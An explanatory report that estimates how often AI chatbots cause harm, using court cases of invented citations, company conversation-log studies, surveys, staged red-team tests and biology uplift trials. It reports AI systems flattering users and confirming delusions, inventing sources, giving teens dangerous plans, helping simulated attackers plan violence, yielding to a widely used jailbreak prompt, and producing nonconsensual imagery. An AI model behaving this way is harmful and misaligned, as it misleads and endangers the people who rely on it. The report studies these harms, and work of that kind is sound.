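Fake citations are very rare compared with the amount of litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented American cases among roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or 1 in 42,000. Using the 1,492 decisions that Charlotin had recorded by October 2026, the rate would be about 1 in 27,000. Clio sells software to lawyers and has an interest in reassuring them, but Charlotin also doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

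The true rate must be higher. Most lawsuits end before anyone files a brief that cites precedents, so 40 million is too large a denominator. The count of fakes is also too small, since it includes only those a judge noticed and wrote about. UNC Law Library counts about 720 such decisions from federal courts and 340 from state courts as of June 2026, although state courts hear the vast majority of American cases. State judges may see fewer fakes, but it's more likely that their rulings are harder to find.

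Looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs would give a much better estimate, because it would catch the fakes that opponents and judges missed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this kind of checking. They would help less with what Hicks calls arguments that quietly hurt the client, because a real case can still be the wrong one to cite.

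The database also can't show which lawyers are most careless. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford CIS studied 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Such firms may check citations less, or they may lack good research subscriptions, as Mata's lawyers did. Large firms may also catch more fake citations before filing.

### Reports, news and an airline's promise

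Errors outside court are harder to find because nobody has the job of opposing a government report. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department, after Christopher Rudge, an academic in Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed. The public had paid for unreliable work, but there is no evidence that the false references left any benefit claimant worse off.

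The source of such errors can be unclear, as it can in court cases. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that a White House report on children's health cited seven studies that didn't appear to exist. The White House blamed formatting problems.

In journalism, false quotations may harm the people or organisations they name. In June 2026 Techdirt carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. A site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed experts from the group in two months, and none of them existed. The group could tell at once that the names were false, but an ordinary reader would have had no reason to check.

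Customers also rely on chatbots. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

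The sum is small, but few cases of overreliance are so well proved. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the tickets showed the purchase, and the tribunal could calculate the loss from the difference in fares. However, the chatbot may have been an older scripted system instead of a language model. The conversation took place in the month that ChatGPT came out, and the tribunal didn't examine how the chatbot worked.

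## Conversation logs and surveys

Court records can prove that particular answers misled people, but they don't show how many other answers were harmless. AI companies keep logs of ordinary conversations, so they can calculate what share were harmful, which lawsuits and incident databases can't show. Pollsters can calculate a share of the people they surveyed, and they can also ask what users did after closing the app.

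### How companies read millions of conversations

Nobody could read a million conversations, and most users wouldn't want a stranger to try, so companies have a language model do the reading. Anthropic's tool for this is called Clio and is unrelated to the legal software company of that name. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes an attribute, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other personal details.
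2. The software groups similar notes into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster.
3. The software drops clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it still contains something like a name or address.

The protection is imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from the results. The third step also makes harm harder to study, because it removes the rarest patterns and the worst harms are rare. To measure how often something happens, researchers therefore have a model label every conversation and count the labels.

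When Anthropic compared its safety filters with Clio's clusters, it found that the filters had flagged some groups of harmless conversations. *Clio* (2024) gives the example of statistics for a fantasy role-playing game character, which list armour, weapons and hit points.

### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 conversations in a million involve a user in crisis. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It flags

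(0.9 × 100) + (0.001 × 999,900) ≈ 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 conversations

The classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations, yet 92% of the conversations it flags are harmless. A company that used the raw count of flagged conversations would report a rate of harm of 0.109%, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

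true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In this example the correction gives the right answer, 100 per million. But if the researchers thought the false-positive rate was 0.05% when it was really 0.1%, they would estimate about 660 per million. The same error would hardly change the estimate for a common subject such as programming.

### ChatGPT users in crisis

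The best-known company estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates, and it warned that future ones might not be comparable.

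ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives a figure of 560,000 for psychosis and mania, calculated the same way. Some users show more than one sign, so the totals overlap and shouldn't be added together. Multiplying them by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people will be in distress from one week to the next.

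OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But its post gives no error rates, so nobody outside the company can correct the estimates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The classifier will also have missed people who hid their plans.

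Even a perfect count of people in crisis would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 2,150 people out of any 800 million would die by suicide in an average week, even if chatbots did not exist. Some of them would have mentioned their suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, as others do to a doctor.

Judging whether ChatGPT harmed users in crisis requires knowing how it replied. OpenAI says its update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and about mental health emergencies, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It didn't publish the starting rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With more than a million such users a week, the starting rate matters for judging whether this was a serious failure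 or a fairly rare one.

OpenAI did publish scores from a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, on which the new model met its standards 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. OpenAI chose conversations that models tended to fail on, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic, so the remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to the 1.2 million. The experts who graded replies for the company agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a failure is partly a matter of opinion.

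### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and colleagues, comes closer to measuring harm because it examines both the user's state and what the chatbot said. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, or their value judgments or actions aren't true to their own values. Since transcripts rarely show someone's deeper values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

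One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion:

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | About 0.5% | 0.076% |
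| Of value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | About 0.5% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 0.9% | 0.01–0.1% |

The figures in the "moderate or severe" column are approximate. Each is the number of conversations that the researchers grouped for closer study, divided by 1.5 million. Distortion of actions is the most common kind overall, but most of it is moderate, as when a user keeps asking what to text a girlfriend. Severe distortion of reality occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,300.

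Only the first kind always matches overreliance, because a user can regret sending a message that Claude wrote even if it contained nothing false. In these conversations, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed with what the user already believed. For instance, it declared "CONFIRMED" when someone offered a technical glitch as proof of surveillance. Most of these conversations got worse as the user sought approval, got it and built on it.

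About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Because software made up some 40% of all use, an average over all conversations understates the risk for someone asking about a relationship.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user adopting a false belief, acting on one or expressing regret. They found such signs in the reality category in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and in the actions category in 0.018%, or about 270. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and the summaries include reports of lost money, legal trouble and damaged health. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it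 wasn't me". This is better evidence than most logs provide, and when users acted, it reaches the second level of proof and sometimes the third, although it rests only on the user's account. Users who came to believe something false may not have acted on it.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people who are harmed may never return to tell Claude. But false positives could make the rates too high. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If the classifier wrongly found actual distortion of reality in 0.02% of conversations, those errors would account for about two-fifths of the 0.048%.

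The study also found a rising trend in a different set of data. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10% but rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the rise was gradual, and people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models could also produce the trend without doing more harm. If they write less broken code, fewer users will send a thumbs down about it, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

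Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for each of the three distortions. They also did so when they had apparently come to believe something false, which makes sense because people who think a false claim is true have no reason to complain about it. They did not do so when they had acted against their own values, which they often regretted. These ratings are a problem for any company that trains models on them. Anthropic tested one of the models it uses to score replies in training and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

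Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders can't check the conversations, although the researchers have published the instructions they gave the classifiers. The findings are unflattering, so the company is less likely to have shaped them. The paper projects 76,000 severe reality distortions a day across 100 million conversations, but this is only a rough estimate because Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's.

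### Offensive and dangerous requests

Academics who can't see company logs have built their own collections by offering free chatbots to people who agree to share their conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million conversations with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 and ran two automatic classifiers over them. At least one classifier flagged 10.5% of users' messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's replies as toxic, while both flagged 3.7% and 2.5%, respectively. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so they prefer the higher figures.

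Of the user messages that one of the classifiers identified as toxic, 89% were sexual, so these figures are less alarming as evidence of hate speech than they look. Someone who asks for erotica and gets it hasn't received offensive content in the sense of unwanted sexual text. A few enthusiasts also sent many of the requests. Judging by internet addresses, 211 people sent one popular prompt for getting around the chatbot's rules 3,903 times, and it worked 62% of the time.

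The chatbot's replies became toxic less often during the study. In April and May 2023, they were toxic more often than the users' messages. The reverse was true after OpenAI updated its models in June, and the toxic share of replies kept falling.

The other large collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), covers a million conversations with many different models. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 54,427 of them (5.4%):

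| Category | Conversations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 3.4% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 2.1% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 0.9% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 0.09% |

A conversation can fall into several categories, and either the user or the model may have written the flagged text. The collection doesn't represent ordinary use. Many of its users were trying out and comparing models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) finds that they tended to start with explicit or hostile prompts. WildChat has a similar bias because people could use it for free and without an account.

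Neither collection gives a rate for dangerous assistance. The "violence" label covers a war novel as well as a request for help with an assault, while a calm question about a former partner's address might get no label. Sharma and colleagues excluded users who showed malicious intent, and the companies' threat reports on criminals describe selected cases, so neither source can supply the rate.

A newer academic study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), counts what a chatbot produced, though it covers images and not text. It examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which people had asked Grok for images, and found that 1,526 (3%) produced nonconsensual intimate imagery. The figure is 2.9% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person shown. People who made repeated requests were responsible for a substantial share. The rate applies to public requests for images,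 a small part of what people do with chatbots, but each case of nonconsensual imagery could have a victim who had never used Grok.

### How many people ask chatbots for advice

Logs donated by users give a better picture of everyday use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people added something personal to a practical request grew to at least a fifth. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which also studied users' own conversations, people mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, but a growing number used it as a companion, usually by voice. Both studies may understate personal use and companionship because donors can withhold their most embarrassing conversations.

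The best surveys are about health. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. In the past year, 29% had used AI for advice about physical health and 16% about mental health, including 9% who talked through their problems with it as they would with a companion. A larger KFF poll in May found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

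Those two results are hard to reconcile, because far fewer people should use AI for health every month than at some point in a year. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 Americans in late 2025, one in four reported using AI for health information, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026). PBS cites a Pew survey from October in which about two in ten got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Overall, between a fifth and a third of American adults seem to use AI for health information.

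There is less evidence about legal advice. The best sign that people use language models for it is still the spread of AI drafting in Californian court complaints.

### How many check the answers

In the first KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a professional. The others may have received correct answers and needed no appointment, as when someone learns that a mosquito bite will stop itching in a few days. Not everyone who saw a doctor went to check the AI's answer, since 41% of users said a major reason for asking was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

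The largest study that covers work is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. These widely quoted figures include people who answered "rarely". 42% said they relied on unchecked output at least sometimes, and 31% said they made mistakes because of AI at least sometimes. A larger share of students, 76%, said they had relied on unchecked output at some point.

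Employees in the survey who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, even after the researchers controlled for employees' knowledge of AI. This supports the old argument that people may stop checking a model's output as it becomes more reliable.

The question about mistakes covered AI in general, and nearly half of these employees also used voice assistants such as Siri. A mistake could also be minor, such as a wrong date that a colleague corrected within the hour. The answers are also fairly old. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* gives November 2024 as the start of the survey, when models were weaker.

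### How many report unsafe advice or injury

Gallup found that 11% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure leaves out bad advice that people didn't notice, and someone who recognises a dangerous dose will usually not take it. The 11% may therefore consist largely of unsafe advice that people didn't follow, plus some good advice that they wrongly distrusted. Users also vary in how closely they check what AI tells them. Only 4% of them strongly trusted its health information, but in KFF's May poll, 69% of those who used AI monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false.

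Global News reports a Canadian Medical Association survey in which people who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to say that their health had suffered as a result. This doesn't prove that AI advice is dangerous, because sick people have more reason to ask for advice and more symptoms to blame on it, and people who never followed AI advice had little opportunity to be hurt by it. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene survey finds* (2026), the association's president describes what seems to be the same result differently, as a fivefold risk of "reporting self-harm" among people who follow online sources. Self-harm normally means injuring oneself on purpose, not having a bad reaction to a remedy.

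The association also surveyed doctors. Of the 645 who answered in April 2026, 97% said they had stepped in after a patient followed false health information from the internet, including AI, according to McGill University's *Expert* (2026). The share of patients affected could still be below 1%. If 1 patient in 300 had such a problem, a doctor with 1,000 patients would have a 96% chance of meeting at least one. The survey also doesn't separate AI from bad websites, which patients were following long before they had chatbots.

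All these surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. People remember a frightening answer better than a slightly wrong one, so surveys of harm overrepresent dramatic cases. Gillespie and colleagues expect employees to underreport careless use, even anonymously, because it makes them look bad. But it can also be comfortable to blame the software for one's own mistake, which would raise the reported number. Above all, people can report only the errors they discovered.

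### Which harm is most frequent?

The available rates use different units, so they can't simply be ranked:

| Harm | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 6.6% of replies in *WildChat*, 2023–24 | Toxic replies, many of them probably requested |
| Offensive content | 0.4% of conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023 | Hate from either side |
| Dangerous assistance | 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, 2025, from OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, not help given |
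| Overreliance | 0.048% of Claude conversations, 2025, in *Who's in Charge?* | False beliefs that users apparently adopted or acted on |
| Overreliance | 31% of employees who use AI, from Gillespie and colleagues | Mistakes at work, at least sometimes |

The two rates for overreliance look contradictory, since one is about 650 times the other. Much of the gap comes from counting conversations in one case and people in the other. If someone has 500 conversations a year and each has a 0.048% chance of leaving them with a false belief, the chance of at least one in the year is

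1 − (1 − 0.00048)^500 ≈ 21%

Risk isn't spread evenly across users, because a few vulnerable users have many of the bad conversations. The two studies also define harm very differently: one looked for serious delusions, while the other counted any mistake at work. Still, an event that occurs in very few conversations can happen to a fairly large share of users.

Mistakes from overreliance are probably the most common of the three harms today, mainly because so many people ask for advice and a large minority don't check it. Most of these mistakes will be small. Toxic text was more common in the early public logs, but much of it was erotica that users wanted, and hate was rare even among people who were testing the models' limits. The logs also show that many people in crisis talk to chatbots, but no one has published a rate for how often chatbots then give them dangerous assistance. OpenAI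 could do so by publishing the starting rate behind its 65% improvement.

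## Tests and trials of help with dangerous acts

Researchers can test whether chatbots will help with dangerous acts by asking for the help themselves, without needing a company's logs. In a staged request, a researcher pretends to want something forbidden and scores the chatbot's reply. In a knowledge test, researchers ask a model hard questions, often about biology, and count the correct answers. In an uplift trial, they give people a task, let only some of them use a model, and compare the results.

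Only an uplift trial measures how much difference a model makes, because only it includes people who work without one.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025) is one of the best-known staged tests, run by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds. One talked about self-harm, one about eating disorders and one about drugs, each using a list of 20 prompts (Vilcarino, 2025). The researchers then repeated the prompts until they had 1,200 replies, and classified more than half as harmful.

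Associated Press journalists reviewed over three hours of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot typically warned against risky activities but then gave detailed, personalized plans for them, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI replied that it was still refining the chatbot.

The 1,200 replies answer only 60 different prompts, so they are less informative than replies to 1,200 different prompts would be. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently ChatGPT fails on it, but another 60 prompts might have produced a rate of 20% or 80%. Campaigners chose the prompts and decided which replies were harmful. Still, a real 13-year-old could easily have done what the researchers did, because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages at the time.

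A second report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026, tested whether chatbots would help with violence. Working with CNN, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in late 2025. The scenarios resembled real attacks, such as school shootings and stabbings, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

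LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies, for example by suggesting targets or weapons. The title quotes what DeepSeek wrote after a discussion of rifles. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time, and Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most requests, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

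Each chatbot gave about 70 of the test's little over 700 replies, so a gap of ten percentage points between two of them could easily be chance. The gap between helping almost every time and refusing most of the time is too large to be chance. This comparison is the most useful part of the test, because if one company's chatbot could discourage an attacker, the other companies' chatbots could have done so too.

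Staged requests can't show how often real teenagers ask such things, whether any of them would act on the answer, or whether the answer would help. The address of a school counts as assistance in a test like this, but anyone can find it on a map. These tests therefore provide only the first level of proof, that the output occurred, and it occurred because a researcher was trying to get it.

These tests also go out of date quickly. Companies run their own versions on each new model, and the results don't always improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model gave harmful replies to single requests slightly more often than its predecessor, mainly about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance, the kind of help a stalker might want. Results can also depend on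 whether testers use the bare model or the finished product. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved how another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, handled harmful requests.

### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in the laboratory. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones, so guessing rarely works. Experts average about 22%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

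When models score more than twice as well as experts, the test can no longer show which model is more dangerous. Small differences in score don't mean much either. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version of Anthropic's testing software, but on the new version Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic plans to drop another of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work.

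A knowledge test also leaves out most of what makes laboratory work hard. Its questions state the problem in technical terms, whereas a novice in the laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each had people plan or research biological tasks in writing, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a real laboratory.

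The trial's 153 participants were recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models, 77 were randomly assigned access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus. Nobody gave them a method or told them which materials to use. The staff who graded their samples didn't know who had used a model.

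The main question was whether people could complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues compared the groups with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share who succeeded with models ÷ share who succeeded without

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
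| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, all results pooled | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it. This does not show that the models made no difference, because the interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from cutting people's success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18.

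The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if the models had helped that much, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

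The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the pooled estimate, the chance that models helped on a typical task was about 86%.

These results need some caution. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the trial because the planned one had so few successes. The cell culture result for all participants narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and is easier to pass. The result for regular attenders was significant, but it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and those people may have differed between the groups. Taken together, the results still make a small benefit more likely than none, and a very large one unlikely.

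The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People using them therefore ordered supplies sooner but not more accurately. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn from video than from text. The researchers had access to models with the safety filters turned off, so safeguards can't explain the weak result.

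The trial also made parts of the job easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain anything illegally or combine the tasks into one project.

### Large gains on a computer

The same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study used eight sets of written and programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with models outscored the experts.

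The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about 3.4 times. That is still a big improvement, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect. The comparison with experts is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so a few unusually good or bad users could have affected the results.

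Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But this figure counts people whose responses gave no sign of difficulty, so it may include some who met a refusal, asked a different model, and didn't think the refusal worth mentioning.

Models helped much more with these written tasks than in the laboratory, mostly because a model can supply a written answer but can't handle living cells for the participant. Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them, and participants' responses often contained text that a model had written. An uplift trial on written tasks is therefore partly another test of the model's knowledge, with a person passing on its answers.

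Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and people with models did no better than people without them (53% against 58%). The models may have had little left to add once both groups had the right source. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, which weakens the comparison.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Models seem to help people find information and get started, but to help much less with the manual work that follows. An attack requires all of these steps, including making a physical product, so citing only Zhang and colleagues overstates the danger, and citing only the main result from Hong and colleagues understates it.

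### Do the results hold for newer models?

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

Better models should fix some of these problems. A model that recommends the right materials would remove an obstacle that delayed participants by days. Users may also get better at using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment can be more informative than a beginner's description. It's harder to predict whether a better model would give someone steadier hands or cleaner technique.

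Later evidence also comes from written work. In a virology trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the comparison group to 0.68 among people with a model, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's findings. This suggests that models still help people with written tasks, but it can't show whether those gains now carry over to the laboratory. Repeating the eight-week trial with current models and several times as many people would answer that question much better than another written test.

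### How companies classify their models

Companies can't wait for such a trial before every release, so they judge from whatever evidence they have. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

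Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it's difficult to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively" assumed so. In the summary of the same document, however, it judges without that caveat that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The classification is a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone having seen a novice succeed, so it doesn't conflict with the laboratory trial. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice.

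Whether a model reaches CB-2 is harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. There were too few raters, and they disagreed too much, for an average to be informative.

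In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evidence, from teams that used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

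Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. There was no group without a model to compare them with, and participants' own beliefs are weak evidence of uplift. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it helped. The low feasibility scores are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's decision.

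Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. He suspects that a model will one day make a sudden leap and that this method won't catch it beforehand. Outside reviewers have related worries. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the judgment on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on exercises with human experts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders can't verify some of the results companies report. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details could help an attacker, but it means the public has to trust a company's judgment of its own product.

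Anthropic's main protection is to release each of its strongest models in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. With these and other measures in place, Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities low but "still not negligible".

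### Acting before anyone is hurt

Why restrict models at all before anyone has traced a mass-casualty biological attack to one? Mainly because a short record without attacks is weak evidence of safety, and it's possible to work out how weak. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years would be

P(no attacks) = e^(−rt)

ChatGPT has been public for four years. Even if attacks happened at an average rate of three every four years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Almost nobody thinks the danger is that high, but four years without an attack are not enough to rule it out by themselves. Waiting for more data is also a bad plan, because a single attack could cause a pandemic.

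The expected harm also depends on how severe an attack would be. If, to use invented numbers, models added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, they would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. In nearly every year, though, there would be no deaths and an incident database would record nothing. The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the real probability. If it were 1 in 10 million, the average would be one death every ten years. Neither uplift study provides this probability, because both measured whether novices could complete set tasks, not whether anyone would attempt an attack, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

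The concern has some support from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that there were five such cases and that no law required the company to act. All five are hazards rather than incidents. The research could have supported a weapon, but that does not show that it was meant to.

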